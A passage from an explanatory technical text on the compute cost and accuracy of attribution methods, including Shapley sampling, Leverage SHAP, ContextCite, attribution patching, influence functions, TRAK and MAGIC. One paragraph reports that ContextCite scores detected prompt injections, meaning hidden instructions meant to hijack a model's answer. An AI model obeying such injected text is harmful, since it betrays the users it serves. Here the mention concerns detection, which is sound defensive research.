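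For a model with 1 billion parameters, the two prices are:

- a forward pass on a 1,000-token prompt: 2 × 10⁹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹² operations;
- training on 20 billion tokens: 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

One retraining takes as much compute as 60 million forward passes, while fine-tuning the same model on 1 million tokens takes as much as 3,000. The compute needed for full retraining is probably one reason so many retraining experiments use fine-tuning or very small models. However, an investigator can reuse retrained models for every test input, whereas scoring the words of a prompt requires new runs for each prompt.

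### The number of runs

The table gives the number of runs for a prompt with 98 sentences, the attention heads of GPT-2 small, and the CIFAR-10 training images.

| | Sentences | Attention heads | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements (n) | 98 | 144 | 50,000 |
| Leave-one-out, n + 1 | 99 | 145 | 50,001 |
| Removing every pair, n(n − 1)/2 | 4,753 | 10,296 | about 1.25 billion |
| Every subset, 2^n | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 2 × 10⁴³ | a number with 15,052 digits |
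| One run is | a forward pass | a forward pass per test input | a training run |

One machine trained 40,000 of Ilyas and colleagues' small classifiers a day. At that rate, the leave-one-out runs in the last column would take about 30 hours with one seed each, and removing each pair in turn would take 86 years. Nobody can run every subset even in the first column, so Shapley and Banzhaf values for more than a few dozen elements are nearly always estimated from a sample.

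### Sampling error

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, credits Castro and colleagues (2009) with the standard way of estimating Shapley values. The investigator adds elements one at a time in a random order, records the gain from each, and averages each element's gains over many such orders. The output after adding one element is also the output before adding the next, so it needs only one run. With 98 sentences, each order takes 97 new runs, because all orders share the runs on the empty and full sets. A hundred orders take 9,702 runs, including the two shared ones, and give every sentence 100 gains.

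In the three-element example, A gains 6 if it comes before B and 0 otherwise, so its gains average 3 with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of an average over m orders is the standard deviation divided by √m:

- 100 orders: 0.3
- 400 orders: 0.15
- 10,000 orders: 0.03

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

This formula needs the standard deviation, which the investigator usually has to estimate from the same sample, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an element adds 6 in one order out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. A sample of 100 orders has a 90% chance of missing that order, in which case the estimated score and the estimated error are both zero. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) argues that the central limit theorem, which Castro and colleagues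 relied on, can't provide an error bound that holds in general.

A safer bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range r between the smallest and largest possible gain. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

m = (r² / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

orders. For an error of at most a tenth of the range with 95% confidence, this is 185 orders, however many elements there are. Getting all 98 sentences right at once takes more, about 414.

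But the bound limits only the absolute error. An error of 0.6 is tolerable for a score of 3 but far too large for the rare element above, whose true score is 0.006. By the same formula, guaranteeing that score to within a tenth of its value takes about 184 million orders. Scoring database entries raises the same problem. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows that sampling gives good relative accuracy for one simple class of queries, because an entry's score there is either zero or not too small. That guarantee no longer holds if the query can include "not", and *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a case in which the number of orders needed grows exponentially with the size of the database.

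### Getting more out of each run

Many of the runs in a random order are wasted. If a classifier reaches nearly its final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training examples, the other 800 can hardly change it. Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley therefore stops each order when the output is close enough to v(all), and gives the remaining examples a gain of zero for that order. In this example, truncation skips four-fifths of the training runs, and those are the longest ones. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, total training time falls by a factor of about 25.

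Truncation can bias the scores, though. Suppose A adds 6, D adds 2 and E subtracts 2, so the full output is 6. Whenever A comes first, the output reaches its final value immediately, so D and E both get zero. Their average scores shrink from 2 and −2 to about 1.3 and −1.3.

Another way to reduce the number of perturbations is to stop sampling elements whose scores are already precise enough. Finding the 20 most important of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters doesn't require precise scores for the rest. Neuron Shapley keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and stops sampling the filter once the interval lies clearly above or below the cut-off. The number of samples a filter needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its score's distance from the cut-off, so a filter ten times further away needs about a hundredth as many. This only helps when the investigator samples filters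 separately, because if every run provides information about every filter, dropping one doesn't reduce the number of runs.

Sharing runs among elements in that way is often more efficient. Wang and Jia's 2023 estimator for the Banzhaf value averages the model's output over the masks that include an element and subtracts the average over those that exclude it. With 400 random masks, each element is included in about 200 and excluded from about 200. Making 200 separate before-and-after comparisons for each of 98 sentences would take 39,200 runs.

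The shared comparisons are noisier because the other elements differ between the two groups of masks. In the three-element example, C always adds 2, so a single before-and-after comparison gives its exact score. With 400 shared masks, the score has a standard error of about 0.26, all of it because A and B are present in some masks and absent in others.

Musco and Witter (2024) explain in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this extra noise makes the same trick perform poorly for Shapley values. Kernel SHAP reuses runs more effectively by fitting all the scores in one regression, so the fitted weights for A and B account for some of the variation that would otherwise add noise to C's score.

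### Choosing the masks

Kernel SHAP samples its masks with probabilities that follow the Shapley kernel. Musco and Witter call this a heuristic, and their method, Leverage SHAP, changes only the probabilities. It first picks a subset size, with every size from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. For 98 elements, subsets that contain only one element or all but one make up about 20% of the masks in Kernel SHAP and about 2% in Leverage SHAP.

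The new probabilities come from leverage scores, which measure how much a data point can influence a regression. (The ratio r_i in Cook's formula for influential observations also comes from leverage.) Calculating the leverage of all 2^n subsets would normally be impossible, but Musco and Witter prove that in this regression a subset's leverage depends only on its size.

For each mask, both methods also run its complement, which contains exactly the elements the mask leaves out. Every element is then present in exactly half the runs, so none gets a misleading score from being present by chance more often than the others.

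In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP's error was about 50% lower on average than that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard software. They also prove that the number of runs needed to bring the fit's squared error close to the lowest any weighted sum can achieve is at most roughly proportional to n log n. The guarantee is weaker when the elements interact strongly, because even the best weighted sum then has a large error. Musco and Witter report that Chen and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee for Kernel SHAP, in 2025.

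A theoretical guarantee of low error doesn't ensure low error in practice. In 2021, Covert and Lee modified Kernel SHAP so that its estimates would be right on average, but found that the modified version performed worse than the original.

Extra runs improve a weighted sum of single-feature scores only up to a point. *ProxySPEX*, which needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to find interactions, tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. As the budget grew, the accuracy of the weighted sum levelled off, while that of *ProxySPEX* kept rising. Once sampling error is small, the remaining error comes from the part of the output that no weighted sum can represent.

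### Scoring 98 sentences with 32 runs

The sources in a language model's prompt are a favourable case, because usually only a few of them matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to score more sentences than they have runs:

1. The model answers a question about a document.
2. The investigator deletes a random half or so of the document's sentences and calculates the probability that the model would give the same answer. She repeats this for each mask.
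3. She converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a weighted sum can go above 1 or below 0 and a probability can't.
4. She fits a weighted sum with an L1 penalty, as for datamodels, and uses the weights as scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

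Ordinarily, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit them equally well. But each sentence has its own pattern of presence and absence across the 32 masks, and the chance that two given sentences share a pattern is about one in 4 billion. If the output rises and falls with one sentence's pattern, that sentence is almost certainly responsible. The L1 penalty favours explanations that involve few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same reason for needing fewer runs than sources. The method would work poorly if an answer depended a little on each of 50 sentences.

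Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two, and usually found only a few such sentences, even in long texts.

The ContextCite paper tested its scores on two models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples per dataset. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scoring, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, both at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely and at predicting the effect of random removals. Using 64 to 256 masks could improve the scores further. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

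The scores also revealed prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model's answer. The injected text ranked first among the sources more than 95% of the time. This test is easier than most because a successful injection has a very large effect by design.

Masks that remove half the text also shorten each run, so the 32 runs take about as much compute as 16 passes over the full document, compared with almost 98 for leave-one-out. Each pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same runs can be used to score each sentence of the response separately.

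### Making leave-one-out affordable

Liu and colleagues look for faster ways to approximate the leave-one-out score. They applied three main methods to Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The speed-ups below are theoretical, and the correlations come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Saving | Speed-up | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
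| Reuse the calculations for text before the removed sentence | 2 times | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Score whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the best ones | 7.7 times in the example below | 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Score with an 8-billion-parameter model instead | about 9 times | 0.94 with the large model's scores |
| Score with a 1-billion-parameter model instead | 70 times | 0.88 with the large model's scores |

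The first saving works because these models process text from left to right. Removing sentence 50 can't affect anything the model computed for sentences 1 to 49, so the model only has to process the later sentences again. In practice the speed-up was about 1.6 times. The same trick would hardly help ContextCite, because a random mask that removes half the sentences usually removes one of the first few.

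In a document of 10 paragraphs with 10 sentences each, the investigator can remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the two with the highest scores, and then remove each of their 20 sentences in turn. This takes 30 runs instead of the 100 needed to test every sentence, and the last 20 runs use a text a fifth as long.

Redundant text can make this shortcut misleading. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score zero, and the investigator may discard both before scoring any sentences. If she discards only one, the sentence stating the fact in the other gets full credit, although its leave-one-out score in the original document was zero. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't rule out such cases, because a few paragraphs with very large effects can produce a high correlation.

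The third saving uses a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one calculates how probable that answer is with each sentence missing. This is reasonable if both models draw on the same sentences, but it could mislead an investigator who wants to know why the large model succeeded where small ones fail. As a compromise, the small model can shortlist sentences for the large one to rescore. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores.

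Together, the savings can make scoring more than 300 times faster, and scoring a response then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues report that the results still match the large model's leave-one-out scores better than earlier methods do, including ContextCite when it uses much more compute.

The two papers use different standards, so they seem to disagree about which method is better. *AttriBoT* measures how well a method recovers the sentences with the highest leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to estimate. ContextCite's random masks produce scores closer to Banzhaf values, and one of its tests measures how well it predicts the effect of random masks. AttriBoT is the better choice for finding out whether deleting one sentence would change an answer. ContextCite is safer if the document is likely to repeat facts, because its masks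 often remove both copies of a fact.

### What no shortcut can guarantee

Some attribution problems have no efficient algorithm, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

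Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, show that exact SHAP scores are at least as hard to compute as counting the inputs a model accepts. They consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer, and average over the missing features with every value equally likely. The scores for an accepted input then add up to 1 minus the share of all inputs that the model accepts. Suppose a model with three features accepts everything except (0, 0, 0). It accepts 7 of 8 inputs, so the scores for (1, 1, 1) add up to ⅛. Subtracting that sum from 1 and multiplying by 8 recovers the 7. Counting accepted inputs is believed to be infeasible for complicated models, and if it is, computing exact SHAP scores for them is infeasible too.

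The difficulty of computing exact SHAP scores depends on the model. Arenas and colleagues give an efficient exact algorithm for decision trees with independent features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with independent features, exact scores can be infeasible even for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) finds that the difficulty also depends on the version of SHAP and the assumed distribution of the data.

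Approximating the score is also hard if the error must be small relative to the score. Arenas and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee such an approximation for all rules of the form "accept if (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or ...", unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Nor can an efficient algorithm always determine which of two features has the higher score.

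These results don't rule out ordinary sampling. When outputs are 0 or 1, each gain lies between −1 and 1, and about 3,000 samples estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is enough to rank a score of 0.3 above one of 0.1. The proofs concern scores that are extremely small or extremely close together, and an investigator can often treat these as zero or as tied.

Finding a circuit is harder, because the investigator has to search for a set of components as well as measure its effect. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study networks made only of MLP layers. They prove that it is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's answer on even one input, and that requiring a match on every possible input makes the problem harder still. The problem remains hard when the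 number of layers is limited. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. A looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size, may still be possible.

ACDC removes edges one at a time. Because it is efficient, it is unlikely to solve this problem in general. Suppose one edge raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing either alone changes the output, so ACDC keeps both, even though the circuit would work just as well without them.

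Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to an easier problem, finding a working circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it. An investigator can solve it by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the model's answer changes. The neurons that remained just before the last removal form a working circuit. The last neuron removed is essential to that circuit, but the others in it may all be superfluous.

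These proofs all concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes small circuits easier to find, much as real prompts tend to have few relevant sentences, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also identify a useful question that is manageable at small scale, namely whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of components from a short list of suspected ones. With about ten components on the list, an investigator can test every combination.

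## When can a gradient stand in for a perturbation?

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each one exactly takes a separate run of the model. A gradient can replace all of those runs with a single calculation. The gradient of the output with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this rate for every number in the network in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

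If an element's value moves from a to a′, the estimated effect is

change in output ≈ (a′ − a) × (gradient at a).

The first-order approximation multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient to predict the change in the output. If the gradient is 3, for example, it predicts that lowering the activation by 2 will lower the output by 6. Most activations are lists of numbers, so the investigator multiplies each number's change by its own gradient and adds up the results.

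### When the slope changes along the way

The approximation assumes that the slope at the starting point holds for the whole distance. For example, f(a) = min(1, a) rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Moving a from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the approximation predicts no change. Using the gradient at 0 doesn't help, because it is 1 there and the predicted change becomes −2.

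Averaging the gradient along the path gives the right answer. The gradient is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is ½ and the predicted change is −2 × ½ = −1. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this averaging for input features in 2017 as integrated gradients. In practice, researchers average over a handful of points, so some error remains.

With several elements, the choice of path also matters. The earlier three-element example fits the formula 6 × min(1, A + B) + 2C, where each letter can now take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose only A moves from 1 to 0. The sum A + B falls from 2 to 1, the gradient for A stays at 0, and A scores 0, which is its leave-one-out score. If all three elements move together, the gradient for A is 0 for the first half of the path and 6 for the second. A then scores 3, B scores 3 and C scores 2, which are the Shapley values in this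 example. Averaging along a path therefore corrects the gradient's estimate of one perturbation, but the investigator still has to choose which perturbation to estimate.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed using the first-order approximation for components, and called the method attribution patching. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the activations, and use one backward pass to find the gradient of the output measure with respect to each of them.
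2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. For each component, multiply the difference between its two activations by the gradient, and add up the results.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the last step is a single line of code. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the whole procedure takes about as much computation as four forward passes, instead of 144 patched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections, or edges, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP scores all edges with a small, fixed number of passes, whereas ACDC has to test them one at a time.

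The gradient can fail for attention heads in the same way as for min(1, a). A head divides its attention among positions using softmax, which flattens out once one position has nearly all the attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 5 higher than the second, so it gets 0.993 of the attention. If a patch makes the first score 5 lower instead, its share falls by 0.99, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.07.

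A second type of failure occurs when effects cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the output, and its effect on later layers subtracts 2, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −3 instead of −2, the head scores 0.

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that these two problems made attribution patching miss important components. When a patch changes what a head attends to, their corrected version, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. It also repeats the backward pass with different layers left out, so that a direct effect and an opposing indirect one don't always cancel. They also show how to bound the probability that AtP\* has still missed an important component. Even uncorrected attribution patching did significantly better than the other fast approximations they tested.

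EAP-IG adapts integrated gradients to edges. It averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, made by mixing the numbers that encode their words. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five blends. For min(1, a), five evenly spaced points starting from the corrupted end give −1.2, which is much closer to −1 than either single gradient. Averaging also allows the use of output measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean output. That divergence has its minimum of zero in the clean run, so a gradient taken only there would be zero for every component.

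Blending the prompts changes all the components at once, like the second path in the three-element example, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate quite the same quantity as patching one component alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, also describes a version that blends activations instead of prompts, but the blending has to be done separately for each layer.

Attribution patching accounts for how later layers respond to a small change. A cruder shortcut ignores the later layers and counts only each layer's direct contribution to the output. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this shortcut on two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so each layer's direct contribution is easy to calculate. Those contributions failed to predict the effects of patching, with average rank correlations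 of −0.256 and −0.027.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the error in attribution patching comes from. Let δ be the change in a component's activation, and H the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the gradient changes. Then

true effect = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

If the output is a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first term is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is also 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the two terms add up to 8.

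They found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron applies a function f to its input z, and the later layers turn the result into the output g(f(z)). The output's second derivative with respect to z is g″ × f′² + g′ × f″. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature, f″, had an error of more than 750%, and the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's. The test was harsh because this correction also omits g′, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output. But the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so the neuron's curvature can't be used in place of the network's.

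Zhang and Wang therefore calculate δᵀHδ through the whole network. If the activation moves so far that one correction overshoots, they divide the path into K equal steps and correct each one, which should shrink the remainder in proportion to 1/K². They tested the method on five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. To measure error, they average the absolute errors in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, then divide by the range of the true effects.

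| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

A single correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, and more than doubled it in the other. For factual recall, five steps removed only 6 to 23% of the error, depending on the model.

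Averaging more gradients along the path may not help much. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3% with 10 gradients and about 18.5% with 35. In theory, the error should shrink towards zero as more gradients are averaged. Either the output changes too abruptly for 35 points to capture, or the gradient calculation and the patch don't change exactly the same thing.

The corrections can still change which components an investigator notices. In GPT-2, head L4H11, which helps to detect the repeated name, ranked 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

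Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to distrust by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. L4H11 had a ratio of 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, 40% of all components exceeded the threshold. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large.

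It is hard to see when this would be better than exact patching. Computing the ratio already requires the one-step correction, so flagging components saves work only if the flagged ones would next go through a method slower than that correction. The correction also needs separate passes for each component. By Zhang and Wang's count, it takes two backward passes, or about as much computation as four forward passes, while patching the component exactly takes one forward pass.

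### Learning from a few exact patches

Later the same year, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used exact patches to correct the other estimates. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on a pattern in the errors: on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to be wrong in the same direction for many components. It works like this for the neurons in one layer:

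1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching, and sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a few neurons from each group exactly and find the median error.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Shift every remaining estimate by the median error.

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. Using the mean would make most of the other estimates worse.

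The tests covered neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on choosing names, recalling facts and matching verbs to subjects. GUIDED-AP used 256 exact patches per layer, about 1% of the neurons in the largest model. A simpler method used the same running time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and left the other estimates unchanged. GUIDED-AP's mean absolute error was lower than the simpler method's by 17 to 26% for Gemma, 11 to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% for Qwen3-32B.

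The random sample is essential. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the resulting error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the name task. GUIDED-AP offers little benefit to someone who only wants the most important neurons, because both methods found nearly all of the top ten. The time it saved also varied by task. On the name task, GUIDED-AP brought Gemma's total error down to 1% of the total effect 7.9 times faster than the simpler method did. The simpler method was faster on verb agreement, and on factual recall GUIDED-AP only reduced the error to 1.2%.

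Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers measured some errors on one set of prompts and used them to correct each head's average effect on new prompts. This cut the error by 75 to 79% for factual recall. The reduction is much larger than those for single prompts, partly because it is measured against uncorrected attribution patching. On the name task, the same correction raised Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimated effects were large. A correction makes the estimate worse if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as the true average error.

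### Influence functions

For training data, a gradient can save much more computation, because each exact measurement requires a whole training run. The classical method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it.

1. Change the weight of one example. Removing example z takes away 1/N of its loss, so the new quantity to minimise is J(θ) − (1/N) L_z(θ).
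2. Follow the shift of the optimum. The gradient of J is zero at θ*. At the new optimum it has to equal (1/N) g_z, where g_z is the gradient of z's loss. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of J by about HΔ, where H is now the Hessian of J. So Δ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹g_z.
3. Read off the change in the output. If g_test is the gradient of the loss on a test input, that loss changes by about

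(1/N) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A positive result means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for everything, the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss for each value x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. For the value 6, g_z = 3 − 6 = −3, so the predicted shift from removing it is −3/4 = −0.75. The true shift is −1, because the mean of the other three values is 2. The predicted shift is 25% too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing one value in four also removes a quarter of that curvature. With 1,000 examples, it would be 0.1% too small.

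The derivation assumes that J has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that modern networks violate all three. They have many equally good solutions, training usually stops before reaching any of them, and H can be flat in some directions or curve downwards in others. H also has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

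Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the Gauss–Newton matrix in this way. These changes make the calculation possible, but the inverse is now 1/λ in any direction that had no curvature, so the scores depend partly on the investigator's choice of λ.

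### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked why influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining so badly for neural networks. They divided the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the influence function describes a shift from the trained ones.
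- The added constant λ holds the parameters close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, further training would change the model even with nothing removed.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- The software solves for H⁻¹g_z only approximately.

The first three parts were the largest for every neural network tested. These parts arise because the influence function measures something other than the effect of training without a given example, not because of errors in the calculation.

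Bae and colleagues wrote down the question it does answer. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, find the parameters that minimise

(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/N) L_z(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The middle term pushes the model to do worse on example z. The other two keep its predictions and parameters close to what they were. The solution is called the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, which measures the change in predictions. For squared error, this divergence is half the squared difference between old and new predictions.

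On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, they tested the influence function's predictions for five networks. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from the start, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the new quantity. They removed only 20 examples, one at a time, and retrained once for each, so random variation between training runs may explain some of the low correlation with retraining. The contrast is still large, and for logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions, all five parts were small.

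Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions remain useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right, because an example that the model can forget without changing its other predictions is worth inspecting. But an artist who asks what a model would have been like without her pictures is asking about retraining. Estimating how the model would change if it forgot her pictures but kept its other predictions doesn't answer that question, even if the estimate is accurate.

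### Compressing the gradients: TRAK and LoRIF

*TRAK* (2023) makes gradient-based attribution practical for larger models. It approximates the trained network's output as a weighted sum of its parameters, and multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. This works because random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients. It then estimates the effect of leaving out each example with a single Newton step, which finds the new optimum as if the loss were a parabola. Finally, it averages the scores over several trained models.

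*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the three approximations separately. The Newton step adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients to too few numbers can make the scores fail at even this. The proofs only cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

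So it helps to keep more numbers per gradient, but storing them for every example takes a lot of space. LoRIF, the method that Li, Le and colleagues tested with 2,550 retraining runs, reduces the storage. It approximates each layer's projected gradient, a grid of numbers, by the product of two short lists. A 192 × 768 grid then takes 960 numbers to store instead of 147,456. LoRIF also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature matrix.

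The table gives results for GPT2-small and about 233,000 training passages. Agreement is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted outputs and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

| Method | Agreement | Storage | Time for 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients, no curvature | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
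| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, most detailed | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

The methods in the first two rows both use projected gradients, but only LoGRA adjusts for curvature, so comparing them shows how much curvature matters. EK-FAC, which doesn't project the gradients, agrees best with retraining but has to recompute the gradients for each new set of test passages.

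Li, Le and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters, for which repeated retraining is impractical. They gave the model one more training step on the passages each method ranked highest. The probability of the test text rose by 0.39% with LoRIF's passages and by 0.18% with LoGRA's. This shows that the passages can teach the model something relevant, but not that the model would have been different without them.

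### Keeping score during training

Influence functions, TRAK and LoRIF all start from a finished model. In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), instead scores the examples as training goes on. In plain gradient descent, an update moves the parameters by −η times the sum of the gradients of the examples in the batch, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the loss on a validation input therefore changes by

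−η × Σ (g_val · g_i),

where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss and the sum covers the examples in the batch. Each example adds its own term whether or not the others are present, so its Shapley value for that update is just that term. Adding these values over all the updates gives its final score. A second-order version includes interactions between examples in the same batch.

The calculation finds the dot products without storing a separate gradient for each example. When the researchers trained GPT2-small on the Pile, a large collection of text, the first-order version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. These tests measured speed, not agreement with retraining. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the investigator needs the validation data before training starts, so she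 can't use the method to investigate an answer that surprises her later.

The scores can also differ from the effect of removal even when every step is exact. Suppose a model has one parameter, which is also its output. It starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway towards the value of a training example. Training on 1 and then on 3 takes it to 0.5 and then to 1.75, so the examples' scores are 0.5 and 1.25. But retraining without the first example gives 1.5, so removing it lowers the output by only 0.25, because the second update halved the first one's contribution.

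### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts for this later erasure by calculating the exact gradient of the final output with respect to each training example's weight, which is normally 1. It works backwards from the finished model through the updates, recording how each example's weight in each update affects the final result. In the example above, it multiplies the first training example's 0.5 by the fraction that survives the second update, ½, and gets the true effect, 0.25.

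The method treats training as a fixed procedure, with the same starting parameters and order of examples, so it predicts how one particular model would have changed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that an investigator can use a single gradient of this kind to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, by adding up the entries for the examples in that subset.

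Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the measured losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's had to be rescaled.

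The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect. Methods like TRAK are designed to predict the average over many training runs, but here they were tested on one specific run, whose random choices MAGIC used in its calculation. Even so, correlations this close to 1 show that gradients can predict retraining very well when the calculation follows the training process exactly.

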